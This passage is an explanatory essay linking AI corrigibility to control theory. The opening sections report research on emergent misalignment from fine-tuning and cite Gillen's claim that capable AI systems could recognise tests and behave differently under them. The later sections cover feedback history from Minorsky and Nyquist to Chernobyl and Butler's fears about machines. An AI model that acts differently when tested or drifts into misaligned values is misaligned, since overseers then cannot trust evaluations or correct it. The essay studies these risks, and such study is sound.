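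One reply is to make the change slowly, testing and patching at every stage. Gillen doubts this would work, since a system as capable as a human researcher could recognise the tests. A commenter on the post asked why there couldn't be a middle ground where the system runs into a new problem and reports it. Gillen conceded that some changes might be gradual enough for that, such as a growing awareness of how little the overseer knows, but expected most to be sudden.

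Gillen concludes that this way of building a corrigible AI is "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen reached this estimate by imagining possible designs and counting the flaws that testing would miss, and admits that this exercise can turn up many implausible flaws. The objection does establish that good test results are weak evidence of a basin, but whether a basin exists is a separate and partly empirical question.

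### Knocking models off course

The closest thing to an experiment on the question is to disturb a model's values and observe the result. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on matched control data did not have this effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual test in *An Emergent Mirage*. A model answers each of eight harmless questions many times, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

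Even harmless training data can be a disturbance. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) were misaligned after models were trained on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52 per cent) after training on scatological ones. Another group had found 4.01 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code. Either good behaviour is easy to dislodge, or the test is measuring something other than bad values.

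Many models, however, barely change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. Larger models tended to be worse affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. This is some evidence against the idea that the basin widens with capability, although 12 models is a small sample.

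Training also seems to produce broad misalignment more readily than a narrow fault. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the broad kind easier to induce. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule in search of a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better aligned in general, but they did not find a convincing one.

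Early evidence suggested that misaligned models were easy to return to safe behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that training on a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress the misalignment, even when the answers came from a different subject. The study makes this claim only for emergent misalignment.

Rao and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the sequence starting with safe advice. The training data contained 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. The model recovered within 40 examples of safe advice and then resisted the second round of risky advice, much as if it had dropped into a deep basin. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery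 disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

Even a robust recovery would support only part of Christiano's argument. When fine-tuning stops, the model's weights stay where they are, so it neither returns nor drifts further. The researchers have to retrain it, using data they already know to be correct. This tests whether correction works when the corrector knows the answer, but not whether a slightly misaligned model would help someone who doesn't know it.

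The misalignment rate is also a poor measure of distance from the safe region. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in quite different ways. The overall rate could therefore fall even as one kind of misbehaviour became more common.

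Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, in a total of 54 runs. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11 per cent of its runs and in one case continued for 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared repeatedly in the prompts. But every run began with the same empty prompt, and Stroganov did not plant a bad value to see whether the model would remove it. The study also measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behaviour.

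*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) disturbs loops in which a model works repeatedly on its own output, by inserting text while the loop runs. It cautions that a cluster of states that looks stable when the loop is undisturbed may be an accident of sampling or of the prompt's wording.

Nobody seems to have tested Christiano's claim experimentally. Max Harms, an AI researcher, has proposed training systems with corrigibility as their only goal, and expects almost-corrigible ones to help their developers make them fully corrigible. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Harms, notes that there have been essentially no benchmarks or training runs to test the idea. A test would have to perturb a corrigible model by different amounts and in different directions, let it take part in its own retraining, and record how far from corrigibility it can start and still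 return.

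## Gain, delay and the margin of safety

Christiano's argument for a corrigibility basin assumes that each round of correction leaves less error than before. But a late correction can enlarge the error, even if its direction was right when the error was measured, because the error may have shrunk or changed sign since then. In Maxwell's governors, the delay came from the inertia of moving parts. The effect of delay is easier to see in a controller that acts on old measurements.

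### Acting on an old reading

Suppose a keeper controls the level of a reservoir by adjusting a sluice, and the readings arrive by post, τ days old. Let x be the height of the water above the set point, in centimetres. For each centimetre of excess in the latest reading, the keeper makes the level fall by k centimetres a day, and for each centimetre of shortfall makes it rise at the same rate. Then

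dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here k is the gain. Suppose it is 1 per day and the water has been 10 cm too high for some time when the keeper starts work.

With a one-day delay, the water reaches the set point after a day, but the keeper is acting on a letter that still shows an excess. The level falls to 5 cm below the set point on day 2, rises to 2.4 cm above it on day 4, and settles after a few more small swings. With a two-day delay, the keeper drains the reservoir to 15 cm below the set point by day 3 and then overfills it to 21 cm above by day 7, and the swings keep growing after that.

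Maxwell's substitution, x = eⁿᵗ, shows where the change comes. It gives n = −k·exp(−nτ), which is not a polynomial and has infinitely many roots, so Routh's table is no help. But at the border between growth and decay the swings keep the same size, so n = iω, where ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per day. The equation then requires that ω = k and ωτ = π/2. The loop is stable only when

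0 < kτ < π/2, or about 1.57

At the limit of stability, one full oscillation takes four times the delay, so the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, just enough to keep the oscillation going.

| Gain k (per day) | Delay τ (days) | kτ | Motion after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | each swing is 22% as large as the one before |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | each swing is 91% larger than the one before |
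| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | each swing is 22% as large as the one before |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 | dies away without oscillating |

Halving the gain makes the two-day loop stable again, but each swing now lasts 9.4 days, compared with 4.7 days with the one-day post. A faster post would have restored stability without lengthening the swings.

### Steering a battleship

Helmsmen deal with late correction by feel. A ship turns slowly and then keeps swinging, so a helmsman who holds the rudder over until the bow points the right way will overshoot. A good helmsman eases the rudder early, then turns it the other way to stop the swing. In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky, an engineer who had served in the Russian Navy, set out to calculate this timing. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) describes his work.

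Let α be the angle by which the ship is off course and ρ the angle of the rudder. For small deviations Minorsky wrote

A d²α/dt² + B dα/dt + Kρ = D

A is the ship's inertia, B the water's resistance to turning, K the effect of the rudder and D a disturbance such as wind. If the rudder angle simply follows the deviation, the swings die away at the rate B/2A. As ships get larger, their resistance grows less than their inertia, so this rate falls. That explained why inventors had steered small vessels this way with some success but failed with large ones. A steady wind also leaves a lasting error, like the offset of Watt's governor.

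Minorsky's better scheme sets how fast the rudder moves, which is equivalent to this rule for its angle:

ρ = nα + m∫α dt + p dα/dt

The first two terms are proportional and integral action, as in the governors of Watt and Jenkin. The integral term eventually settles at the rudder angle needed to counter a steady wind. The third term is derivative action, which responds to the rate of turn. If n is 2, p is 6 seconds and the integral term is left out, then when the ship is 3 degrees off course and swinging back at 1 degree per second, the rudder angle is 2 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 0, so the rudder is already amidships. At 1 degree off course and the same rate of swing, the angle is −4 degrees, and the rudder is slowing the turn.

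Using Hurwitz's test, Minorsky found that the three-term scheme is stable when all its terms have the correct sign and

n(B + Kp) > Am

Derivative action therefore works like extra resistance from the water, much as Maxwell's thick liquid did for Jenkin's governor. Too much integral action makes the ship unstable. Minorsky also allowed for small lags. If the proportional signal arrives T seconds late, the damping falls from B + Kp to about B + Kp − KnT, so the loss is again gain times delay.

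Minorsky argued that derivative action catches a disturbing motion while the motion is still small, but that no rudder control can act before the motion has begun. He therefore objected to describing derivative action as anticipation, as people often do.

The US Navy let Minorsky test his equipment in 1923 on the battleship *New Mexico*, whose steering gear allowed continuous control. Bennett found from the published circuits that these trials used only proportional and derivative action, although they are sometimes taken for a test of the three-term rule. The ship settled into a yaw of 2 degrees to either side. Minorsky could have strengthened the derivative signal, but it was easier to add a response to angular acceleration. *Automatic steering device*, a US patent, says that this acceleration "entirely escapes" the helmsman's notice. With this response added, the yaw became very small,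 and the rudder moved by no more than 2 or 3 degrees.

The Navy removed the equipment anyway. One of its captains later said that the crews at sea were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering". Elmer Sperry's rival autopilot took the commercial market. The 1922 paper had few readers outside naval engineering, and three-term control reached factories largely without its influence. The Taylor Instrument Company added derivative action, which it called "preact", to an industrial controller in 1936. Engineers now call three-term control PID control, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms.

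### The amplifier that sang

Telephone engineers met the same problem at much higher speeds. A long line needed amplifiers to restore the fading signal, and each amplifier added some distortion. According to Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier*, the number of amplifiers in 3,000 miles of line rose from a handful in 1914 to 600 in 1941, so even slight distortion in each would add up.

On 2 August 1927 Harold Black, a young engineer at Bell Labs, thought of a solution while crossing the Hudson on a ferry. He wrote it on a blank page of his newspaper, as *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* recounts. He would build an amplifier far stronger than necessary and feed part of its output back, reversed, to cancel most of its input. If the amplifier multiplies a voltage by μ and the circuit returns a fraction β of the output, the overall amplification is

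μ/(1 + μβ)

With μ = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the gain with feedback is 99.0. If the tubes age and μ falls by a fifth, to 8,000, the gain is still 98.8. It depends almost entirely on β, which engineers can set with simple, stable components.

The method worked as well as calculated. Black (1934) reported in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* that raising the supply voltage from 240 to 260 volts changed the amplification by less than 0.01 decibels, against about 0.7 decibels in a comparable ordinary amplifier. In a trial at Morristown, New Jersey, engineers connected 70 of the new amplifiers in a row, with highly satisfactory results.

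In a recollection quoted in the lecture slide *The Benefits of Negative Feedback*, Black said he would get what he wanted if he fed the output back in reverse and "kept the device from oscillating". Preventing oscillation was the difficult part. Engineers called it "singing", and it usually began at frequencies outside the range the amplifier was meant to carry. Every stage delays the signal a little, and at a high enough frequency that small delay is half a cycle. The reversed signal then comes back in step with the input and reinforces it.

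Black at first expected singing, or self-sustained oscillation, whenever a signal at some frequency returned around the loop in phase and at least as strong as it started. His experiments suggested that this condition was incomplete, and he took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist.

### Nyquist's test

Let L be the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a steady tone, including the reversal. The size of L is the loop gain. L is generally a complex number because the trip also shifts the tone in time. In *Regeneration Theory* (1932), Nyquist found that two obvious ways of predicting whether a loop will sing both fail.

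One way to calculate the strength of a tone in a feedback loop is to add up its trips around the loop, 1 + L + L² + L³ and so on, where L is the loop gain, the factor by which each trip multiplies the tone. This sum has no limit when the magnitude of L is above 1, which suggests that an amplifier with L = −100 should oscillate, but engineers had built such amplifiers and they did not. Another way is to assume that the tone has settled and solve for its strength, which gives 1/(1 − L). For L = 2 the result is −1, a finite voltage, although a real circuit with L = 2 is unstable. The sum leaves out how the tone builds up after it is switched on, and the formula applies only if the tone settles.

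Nyquist's test avoids both mistakes. The engineer cuts the loop at one point, sends in a tone, and measures the strength and timing shift of the tone that comes back. The engineer plots L as a point whose distance from the centre is the loop gain and whose direction is the timing shift. They repeat this for every frequency, join the points into a curve and add its mirror image. The point 1 represents a tone that returns exactly as it left and can therefore sustain itself. The loop is stable if this point lies outside the closed curve and unstable if it lies inside.

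One of Nyquist's examples is a loop with four identical stages and a reversal. Each stage passes slow signals unchanged but weakens and delays fast ones. At one frequency, each stage delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle and reduces its strength to 71 per cent. Together, the four stages delay it by half a cycle, which undoes the reversal, and reduce it to a quarter of its strength. The curve therefore crosses the line from 0 through 1 at a quarter of the loop gain for slow signals, so the loop is stable only if that gain is below 4. If the gain is 2, the curve crosses at 0.5 and the loop is stable. If it is 8, the curve crosses at 2 and encloses the point 1, and the loop oscillates.

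With only two such stages, the delay stays below half a cycle at every finite frequency, so the loop is stable at any gain. Adding stages to get more amplification also adds delay.

Nyquist's rule also explained why an amplifier can be stable even though some tones return in step and stronger than they left, which had puzzled Black. Its curve can cross the line beyond 1 twice, doubling back so that the point 1 remains outside. As the engineer turns the gain up from zero, such an amplifier can go from stable to unstable, back to stable, and perhaps to unstable again. Turning the gain down can therefore start an oscillation in this kind of loop, whereas in the reservoir less gain is always safer.

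As Bissell points out, engineers can plot the curve from measurements, without an equation for the system. This was a large advantage over Routh's test. But an engineer who calculates the curve can still leave out something important. Nyquist described a circuit whose curve appears to leave the point 1 safely outside at high gain. Any real circuit has a little stray capacitance, which weakens extremely fast signals to nothing. This extends the curve to the centre and puts the point inside it.

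### Margins

A loop that barely passes Nyquist's test may become unstable as tubes age and loads change. Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Labs, introduced two measures of how far a loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the curve reaches the critical point. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where its gain is 1. Bode also redrew the diagram without the reversal, which moved the critical point to −1, where engineers still put it.

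The four-stage loop with a gain of 2 has a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 49 degrees. The reservoir with a one-day post has a gain margin of 1.57. Before the swings stopped shrinking, either the keeper could respond 57 per cent more strongly or the post could take 57 per cent longer, but not both.

Bode proved that in any circuit engineers can build, cutting off the gain more steeply with frequency brings more lag. A designer who keeps the gain high where it is useful and cuts it off sharply before the delay becomes dangerous therefore adds lag. *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design* (Bode, 1940) opens by describing the designer of a feedback amplifier as "a creature of mixed emotions", pleased by the promised improvement but aware that the amplifier may "burst into uncontrollable singing".

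### The price of suppressing errors

Another of Bode's results sets a limit on every feedback controller of a certain kind, however clever its designer. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance that repeats at frequency ω. At S = 0.1 the feedback cuts the error tenfold, and at S = 2 it doubles it. If the system is stable without control, then

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0

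where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. Reductions at some frequencies must be paid for by amplification at others. A later version covers systems that run away when left alone. There the integral equals π times the sum of the rates at which the unstable motions grow, so the controller has to amplify more than it suppresses.

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, first gave *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) as a lecture in 1989. He compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Some theorists had argued that the law hardly matters, because a designer can spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein answers that this would require precise control of the loop at all those frequencies. Real sensors, computers and motors behave predictably only up to a certain frequency, which he calls the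 available bandwidth, so nearly all the dirt has to fit below it.

Suppose a controller must cut errors tenfold at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 cycles per second, and the available bandwidth is 100 radians per second. The reduction contributes 10 × ln 0.1 = −23.0 to the integral. The remaining 90 radians per second must contribute +23.0, an average of 0.256 per radian per second. Since e⁰·²⁵⁶ is 1.29, errors in that range grow by 29 per cent on average. If the system also has an unstable motion that grows like e¹⁰ᵗ, the same range must contribute another 10π, or 31.4, and the average factor rises to 1.83. The factor increases steeply as the available bandwidth shrinks.

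| Available bandwidth (rad/s) | Average amplification above 10 rad/s, stable system | The same, with an unstable mode at 10 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 40 | 2.15 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 231 |

Anyone can feel this limit by balancing a stick on one hand. A shorter stick falls faster. Stein estimates a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second. At that bandwidth, even an ideal balancer amplifies disturbances twofold with a four-foot stick and fourfold with a one-foot stick.

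The X-29, an American research aeroplane with forward-swept wings, was about as hard to fly by hand as a one-foot stick is to balance. Its unstable motion grew at a rate of 6 radians per second, and its flexible fuselage and its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Several design teams worked on the controller with modern software and discovered only late that no design could reach the phase margin of 45 degrees that military rules required, since the best possible was about 35. The aeroplane could fly only because the authorities relaxed the rule, and it made 374 flights without an accident. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the rate of the instability.

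### An optimal controller without a margin

The X-29 teams' software followed a style of design that had become popular in the 1960s. The designer writes down a model of the system and its noise, chooses how to weigh errors against control effort, and computes the controller that minimises their weighted total. If this controller can measure every variable in the model, its phase margin is guaranteed to be at least 60 degrees. Usually some variables have to be estimated from noisy measurements. The combination of an optimal estimator and an optimal controller is called LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. Engineers wondered what margins LQG guaranteed.

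The abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reads "There are none." Doyle proved this with a single counterexample, a system with two variables. In it, the controls act on the real system m times as strongly as the model assumes, and the controller is optimal for m = 1. With moderate settings, the loop becomes unstable once m exceeds about 1.06. If the designer raises both the penalty on errors and the assumed noise from 1 to 10,000, m = 1.0001 is enough to make the loop unstable. Raising them further can make the margin arbitrarily small.

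Some LQG controllers are still robust. In Doyle's own system, a designer who assumes that very strong noise enters only alongside the control signal gets a phase margin of about 60 degrees. Doyle showed only that optimality does not guarantee safety when the model is slightly wrong, so designers have to check each controller's margins.

### Gripen and Chernobyl

Stein thought his profession had come to admire proofs more than it respected the machines. An unstable machine depends on its controller at every moment, so engineers often install three copies that vote, which keeps the system working if one fails. Voting can't catch a design error, because every copy has the same one. The X-29 therefore carried three backup channels with different, simpler controls.

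Feedback can stabilise an unstable machine only within the limits of its actuator. In the system dx/dt = x + u, where the control u must stay between -1 and 1, full control can bring x back from 0.9 but cannot stop it growing from 1.1. No control law can extend the basin of attraction beyond |x| = 1. A limit on the actuator's speed has a similar effect, because a larger error calls for a larger command, which takes longer to carry out and so adds more delay.

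The Swedish Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29. On 2 February 1989 a prototype crashed on landing during one of its first test flights, and the pilot survived. The control hardware was working, but the aircraft's control surfaces reached their maximum speed and could no longer keep up with commands, which made the control laws unstable. Engineers rewrote the laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, before another redesign fixed the problem.

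Stein's second case is the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. In that design, more steam in the cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. At full power other effects outweighed this positive feedback, but at low power the reactor was unstable. A written rule therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat.

During preparations for an electrical test at Chernobyl, an operator forgot to switch on the automatic power hold, and the reactor's output fell to 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to 200 megawatts by pulling out control rods, until only six to eight remained in a core that required at least 30. Twice they switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the test began and they cut the steam to a turbine, steam built up in the tubes. The power controller drove in all its available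 rods at top speed, but this was too little and too slow to stop the power from rising to an estimated 100 times its rated level. Later investigations found that the rods' graphite ends also strengthened the reaction as they first entered the core.

Stein estimates that the instability grew no faster than the fall of a ten-foot stick, which is easy to balance by hand. But the operators had used up the means of correcting it before they needed them. Stein counts the operators and the plant's rules, as well as the hardware, as parts of the control system, and on that view the control system drove the reactor to a state from which it could not recover. He also blames the designers for relying on a written rule when they could have built equipment to enforce it.

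### Before borrowing the theorems

Stein's treatment of the operators is hard to extend to a company or an AI system because most of the mathematics, like Routh's test, requires a linear system that does not change over time. Repeated retraining is meant to change an AI system, so the system can meet this requirement only roughly and for a while. The simple forms used here also need a single measured error, whereas a model can go wrong in many ways at once.

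Where these conditions nearly hold, the formula may still need changing. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to refuse 30 per cent of a mixed set of requests, and it refuses 40. With each new version, the developer corrects the full error in the latest figures, but those figures describe the version before the current one. The rate then goes 40, 30, 20, 20, 30, 40, and the cycle repeats. Because the corrections come in steps, the limit of π/2 no longer applies. For the swings to die out, the developer must correct less than 100 per cent of the measured error each time, or less than 62 per cent if the figures are two versions old. This assumes that training changes the refusal rate by the amount intended, which the developer would have to check.

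Nyquist's test seems better suited to AI because it doesn't require an equation for the system. A company could plant known faults at various rates and measure how strongly and how late its reviewers respond. But the basic test requires the system to be stable with the loop cut, and the response to a test must match the response in normal use. Gillen expects capable AI systems to recognise tests, which would make the two responses differ.

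Bode's integral is the easiest of these results to misuse. It describes a trade-off between different frequencies of the same error, in a linear loop whose response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, and the trade-off matters only if the available bandwidth is finite. It does not imply that making an AI system safer in one respect must make it more dangerous in another. It also applies only to feedback, so a company that prevents a fault before release, or redesigns the product so that the fault cannot arise, is not subject to this limit.

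Doyle's counterexample is a reason to ask for separate evidence when someone argues that a system will be robust because it scored best under the conditions its designers assumed. The counterexample concerns LQG controllers, however, and proves nothing about the margins of a trained model.

The limit on the strength of correction rests on the fewest assumptions. Suppose the number of uncorrected faults in a system grows by 10 per cent a week and its reviewers can fix at most 100 a week. They can catch up if there are fewer than 1,000 faults, but above 1,000 the backlog grows even if they find every fault immediately and make no mistakes, unless the growth rate falls or more reviewers are hired.

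## Taming, governing and steering in writing about machines

Somebody chooses a set point before a controller does any work. Boulton wanted a certain engine speed, and a ship's captain wants a certain course. Control theory takes that choice as given, but people often express an opinion about it through the words they use for controlled machines. Four images recur. A rider tames a horse and then chooses where it goes, though the horse keeps its strength and some of its habits. A master commands a slave, who supplies the labour and has no say. A self-governing body, such as a market, keeps its balance with nobody in overall charge. A helmsman holds a course that someone else has usually chosen, and decides only how to meet the wind and waves.

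The English word "governor" comes from the Greek *kubernan*, to steer, through the Latin *gubernator*, as Mindell (1996) explains in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of American control engineering from 1916 to 1945. Norbert Wiener took "cybernetics" from the same Greek root. In Maxwell's day "governor" was also slang for a father or an employer, and a humorist pretended to think that Maxwell's paper *On Governors* was about the slang term. The joke complained about the "encroachments of Slang", according to its entry, *A Growing Evil*, in the Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical index.

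### Taming the beast

Elmer Sperry, whose autopilots beat Minorsky's in the market, called the aeroplane a "beast of burden" that was "obsessed with motions". Mindell thinks the phrase captures how Sperry's company saw its work. The company rarely designed ships or aeroplanes, but added controls to machines that had become too large or fast for people to handle, much as a rider adds stirrups to a horse. On this view, a control system takes away the machine's independence and puts the machine under the rider's will.

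The company's 1922 ship autopilot, the Gyropilot, connected a gyrocompass to the ship's wheel. A gyrocompass finds true north by sensing the Earth's rotation, so an iron hull does not disturb it. When the ship strayed from its heading, the Gyropilot turned the wheel to bring it back. The device soon became known as "Metal Mike".

Sperry's copywriters personified its automatic steering device inconsistently. One advertisement imitated a sailor's notice seeking work as a wheelsman. The applicant was sober, never asked for time off, did not talk back or eat, and wanted 54 cents for a 24-hour day. In a sales pamphlet that Mindell calls racist, an Arab captain sees the wheel turning by itself and decides that the ship is possessed. His American host tells him that an angel is steering, and that only Christians can see it.

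The company also sold a recorder that drew the ship's actual course on paper, so owners could compare helmsmen. *Fortune* magazine reported in 1940 that helmsmen regarded it as a mechanical company spy.

Metal Mike spared the helmsman the tiring job of steering, but he now had to manage the device that steered. He had previously had one input, the wheel, and with the Gyropilot he had seven, by Mindell's count. The old wheel still worked when the device was off, and a clutch disconnected the device altogether. A smaller wheel set the heading or, in another mode, moved the rudder directly. Three others were for tuning. The "weather adjustment" set how far the ship could yaw before the device reacted, "initial rudder" eased the rudder as the ship came back, much like Minorsky's derivative action, and "rudder ratio" was the gain. With poor tuning, the system steered inefficiently and sometimes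 did not work at all. The helmsman also had to judge when to take over the steering again, for instance on entering a harbour.

The navy wanted its helmsmen to be as predictable as its ships. In a 1932 publication for naval customers, Sperry's company supposed that training could turn a helmsman's responses into reflexes, but added that the man at the wheel was "unfortunately not an average but an individual". It proposed letting the machine steer during battle while he stood by. Mindell concludes that the control system tamed and standardised the operator as well as the machine. His evidence for this is largely sales literature, which shows what the company wanted better than it shows what happened on the bridge. American crews strenuously opposed automatic steering in Minorsky's day, which suggests that they were not tame.

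Some operators benefited from sharing control with a machine. In 1933 the aviator Wiley Post flew around the world alone with a Sperry autopilot. He napped while it held the aeroplane steady, and flew by hand when it broke down. The metaphor of rider and beast describes this poorly, because Post and the autopilot took turns flying.

### Commanding the slave

The "servo" in "servomechanism" means slave. In the 1870s, the French engineer Joseph Farcot called powered steering gear a *servo-moteur* or *moteur asservi* (enslaved motor). The helmsman moved a light control and the engine moved the heavy rudder to match.

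Of the four pictures, the machine as slave is the closest to the engineering. A servomechanism compares the command with the position of the load and drives the load until the two agree. It has no part in choosing the command, and a good one carries out a foolish command as exactly as a sensible one, so all the responsibility stays with whoever gives it. But a human slave has purposes of his own and obeys under threat. Calling a motor a slave implies obedience without the coercion or the chance of a revolt. Wiener later raised the possibility of revolt again in his warnings about machines that learn.

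Sperry's engineers eventually applied the word to people who followed a machine's signals. Their anti-aircraft equipment relied on operators to connect parts of the system that no mechanism yet joined, and these operators became known as "human servomechanisms".

### Governing a body that balances itself

Early modern Europe inherited both clockwork and feedback devices from older civilisations. Europeans embraced clocks but left feedback mostly to artisans. Mayr, in *Authority, Liberty and Automatic Machinery in Early Modern Europe* (1986), argued that the reason was partly political. In a clock, the weight or spring drives one wheel, which drives the next, with no feedback from later wheels to earlier ones. Continental writers found in this a flattering picture of monarchy. In that picture, a subject who acted on his own was like a faulty wheel, and his independence was a defect rather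 than a form of freedom.

British writers, by contrast, were disparaging clocks by the sixteenth century, and in the eighteenth they came to admire systems that balance themselves. Mayr therefore associated clockwork with an authoritarian idea of order and self-regulation with a liberal one. His main liberal example is Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776). When cloth is scarce, its price rises, more weavers make it, and the price falls again without anyone directing it. Smith applied similar reasoning to the pay of different occupations and the size of a nation's working population. michaelgheller's *Wootton, Mayr, David Hume, Adam Smith on Feedback Machines and Social Science* quotes Mayr's description of how economic thought moved from an equilibrium that someone maintains "by conscious effort" to one that maintains itself.

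James Watt, a friend of Smith's, introduced his governor twelve years after the book came out. Mindell warns that there is only circumstantial evidence that either man got the idea from the other, and that Watt did not think of his device as a self-regulating system. *Politics and Pendula*, Shalizi's 1999 review of Mayr's book, criticizes the thesis more strongly. Mayr searched the liberal writers diligently but found no feedback machines in their work, and the inventors showed no sign of taking inspiration from the liberals. Britain and Holland were also the leading makers of clocks in the eighteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that clocks offended British ideas of liberty.

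Shalizi suggests instead that writers choose their emblems from the machines around them, through luck, tradition and aptness, and that their choices have little effect on which machines people build. The history of Watt's governor fits this account better than Mayr's, because the governor descended from a millwright's device for pressing millstones together.

The governor is only partly a liberal emblem, because Boulton and Watt chose the speed it imposed on their engine, whereas nobody chooses the price at which a market settles. It held that speed all day without further orders, which might also have appealed to an absolute monarch. Mindell places Smith's market next to another self-regulating system of the period, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which the inmates behave because a guard could be watching at any moment. The warden sets the standard for their behavior, as Boulton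 and Watt set the engine's speed.

The governor entered biology in 1858, in Wallace's *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, the essay that set out his version of natural selection. Wallace argued that an animal with a serious uncompensated weakness soon dies, so no such weakness can become large in a species. He wrote that this works "exactly like" the centrifugal governor, which corrects irregularities "almost before they become evident". He overstated how well governors worked, since some governed engines hunted, meaning that their speed kept rising and falling instead of settling.

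Wallace's comparison of natural selection to a governor describes a real loop, which the anthropologist Gregory Bateson later recognised as negative feedback. But nobody fixed a set point for selection, and it corrects a species by killing individuals, whereas a governor corrects the same engine that has gone wrong. The comparison also covers only half of Wallace's theory. His main conclusion was that varieties can move further and further from the original type, with no definite limit, whereas a governor is meant to keep an engine's normal speed from drifting.

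### Butler's war on the machines

Five years later Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, drew a gloomier conclusion from Darwin's theory. He published it as "Cellarius" in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch.

He argued that machines have descended from simple ancestors such as the lever and are developing much faster than animals or plants. People keep and improve the useful ones, which does for machines what natural selection does for living things. Engineers are also giving them more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He concluded that machines will one day surpass us. They will still need people to fuel, repair and build them, so they will probably treat us kindly, as we treat our horses and dogs.

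In this story, people come to depend on machines because many owners each buy a better engine for ordinary reasons, and this can happen without any machine wanting power. Butler thought this dependence had already begun, with more men every day "bound down as slaves to tend them".

The weak step in Butler's argument is the one from self-regulation to intellect. A governor holds an engine at a speed but cannot prefer one speed to another, and making it more accurate does not bring it closer to doing so. A second objection is that selecting machines for usefulness seems to favour obedient ones. Butler partly answered this by arguing that people would find machines that reproduce without help useful and would work towards them, even though such machines would no longer need people.

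The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler says that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. By the same reasoning we would be servants of our crops, since we could not abolish farming either, and we do not usually think of farming that way. But such dependence is a practical problem. An operator who depends on a machine too much to switch it off has one control fewer than the designer intended, even if the switch works. Domestication may also be less comfortable than Butler suggested. Wallace had observed that half of a domestic animal's senses and faculties are useless to it, and that some breeds would soon die out in the wild.

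Butler expanded the letter twice and then worked it into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about a remote country where a professor has persuaded the people to destroy their advanced machines. The professor's treatise covers some points the letter left out. He notes that when one train whistles a warning, another backs away only because its driver hears the whistle, and he sees no reason why the machine should not one day hear it itself. In control terms, the driver is the sensor and the controller, and the professor expects the machine to take over both jobs.

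He fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine, and he admits that people without tools would be extinct in six weeks. So the Erewhonians compromise. After a long argument over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, they agree to destroy only what they have invented in the past 271 years.

A second Erewhonian author answers that machines are extra limbs. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm of the man digging with it, and a forearm has no interests of its own. Sperry's company made a similar claim in the 1940s, when it described its products as extending the operator's skill and endurance. The comparison works well for a spade but is less convincing for a machine that steers a ship while its operator is asleep.

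It is unclear how far Butler believed the professor. Some reviewers took the chapters as an attack on Darwin. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition and professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He presented the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. Wiener and others have still taken the warning seriously.

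### Technology out of control

A century later, Butler's fear was respectable enough that Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, found versions of it in the work of physicists, biologists and economists. John Kenneth Galbraith thought people were becoming the servants of the machine they had made to serve them. René Dubos wanted technology to be "once more the servant of man instead of his master". Another writer Winner quotes insisted that technology "must be tamed".

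Winner calls the belief that technology has escaped human direction "autonomous technology". The adjective comes from moral philosophy, where Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous if it follows laws it gives itself. Calling technology autonomous reverses the expected relation, in which people make the laws and their tools follow them. The French writer Jacques Ellul concluded that people lose autonomy as technology gains it.

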